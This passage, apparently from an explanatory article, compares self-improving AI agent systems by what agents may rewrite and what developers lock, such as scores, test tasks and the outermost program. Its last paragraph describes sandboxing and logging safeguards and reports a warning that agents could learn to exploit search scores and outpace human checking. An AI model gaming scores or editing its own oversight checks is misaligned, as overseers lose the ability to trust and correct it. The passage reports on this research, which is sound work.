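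In all these experiments, people kept control of some part of the process that selects agents. Zhou's system lets a model edit an unusually large part of that process. One program plays text-based games, a second rewrites the first, and a third rewrites the second's strategy, all using the same model. But Zhou locked the code that runs the third program and kept the scores and the choice of test tasks out of the agent's reach.

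| System | What agents can change | What developers control |
|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Tools and ways of working | Group size, sharing, ranking and tests |
| Zhang and colleagues | The task agent and the method of improving it | Tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |
| Zhou | The harness and the strategy for rewriting it | The outermost program, scores and test tasks |
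| Iacob and colleagues | The coder, reviewer and meta agent | The scoring code, orchestration code and known cases |
| Hebbar and colleagues | The harness and model parameters | The task description and the test of success |

Developers also decide how much computation a system may use and whether each run starts with one agent or several. If they launch a manager and eight coders every time, the team will persist even if its notes and code don't favor group work. Unlike a termite colony, the team would also end if developers changed one setting.

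Zhang and colleagues ran their agents' code in a closed environment without general internet access, limited its time and computing power, and recorded every change. They kept the final test tasks hidden, but warn that agents could still learn to exploit the scores used during the search. They also expect such safeguards to come under strain as self-improving systems become more capable, because the systems may change faster than people can check them.
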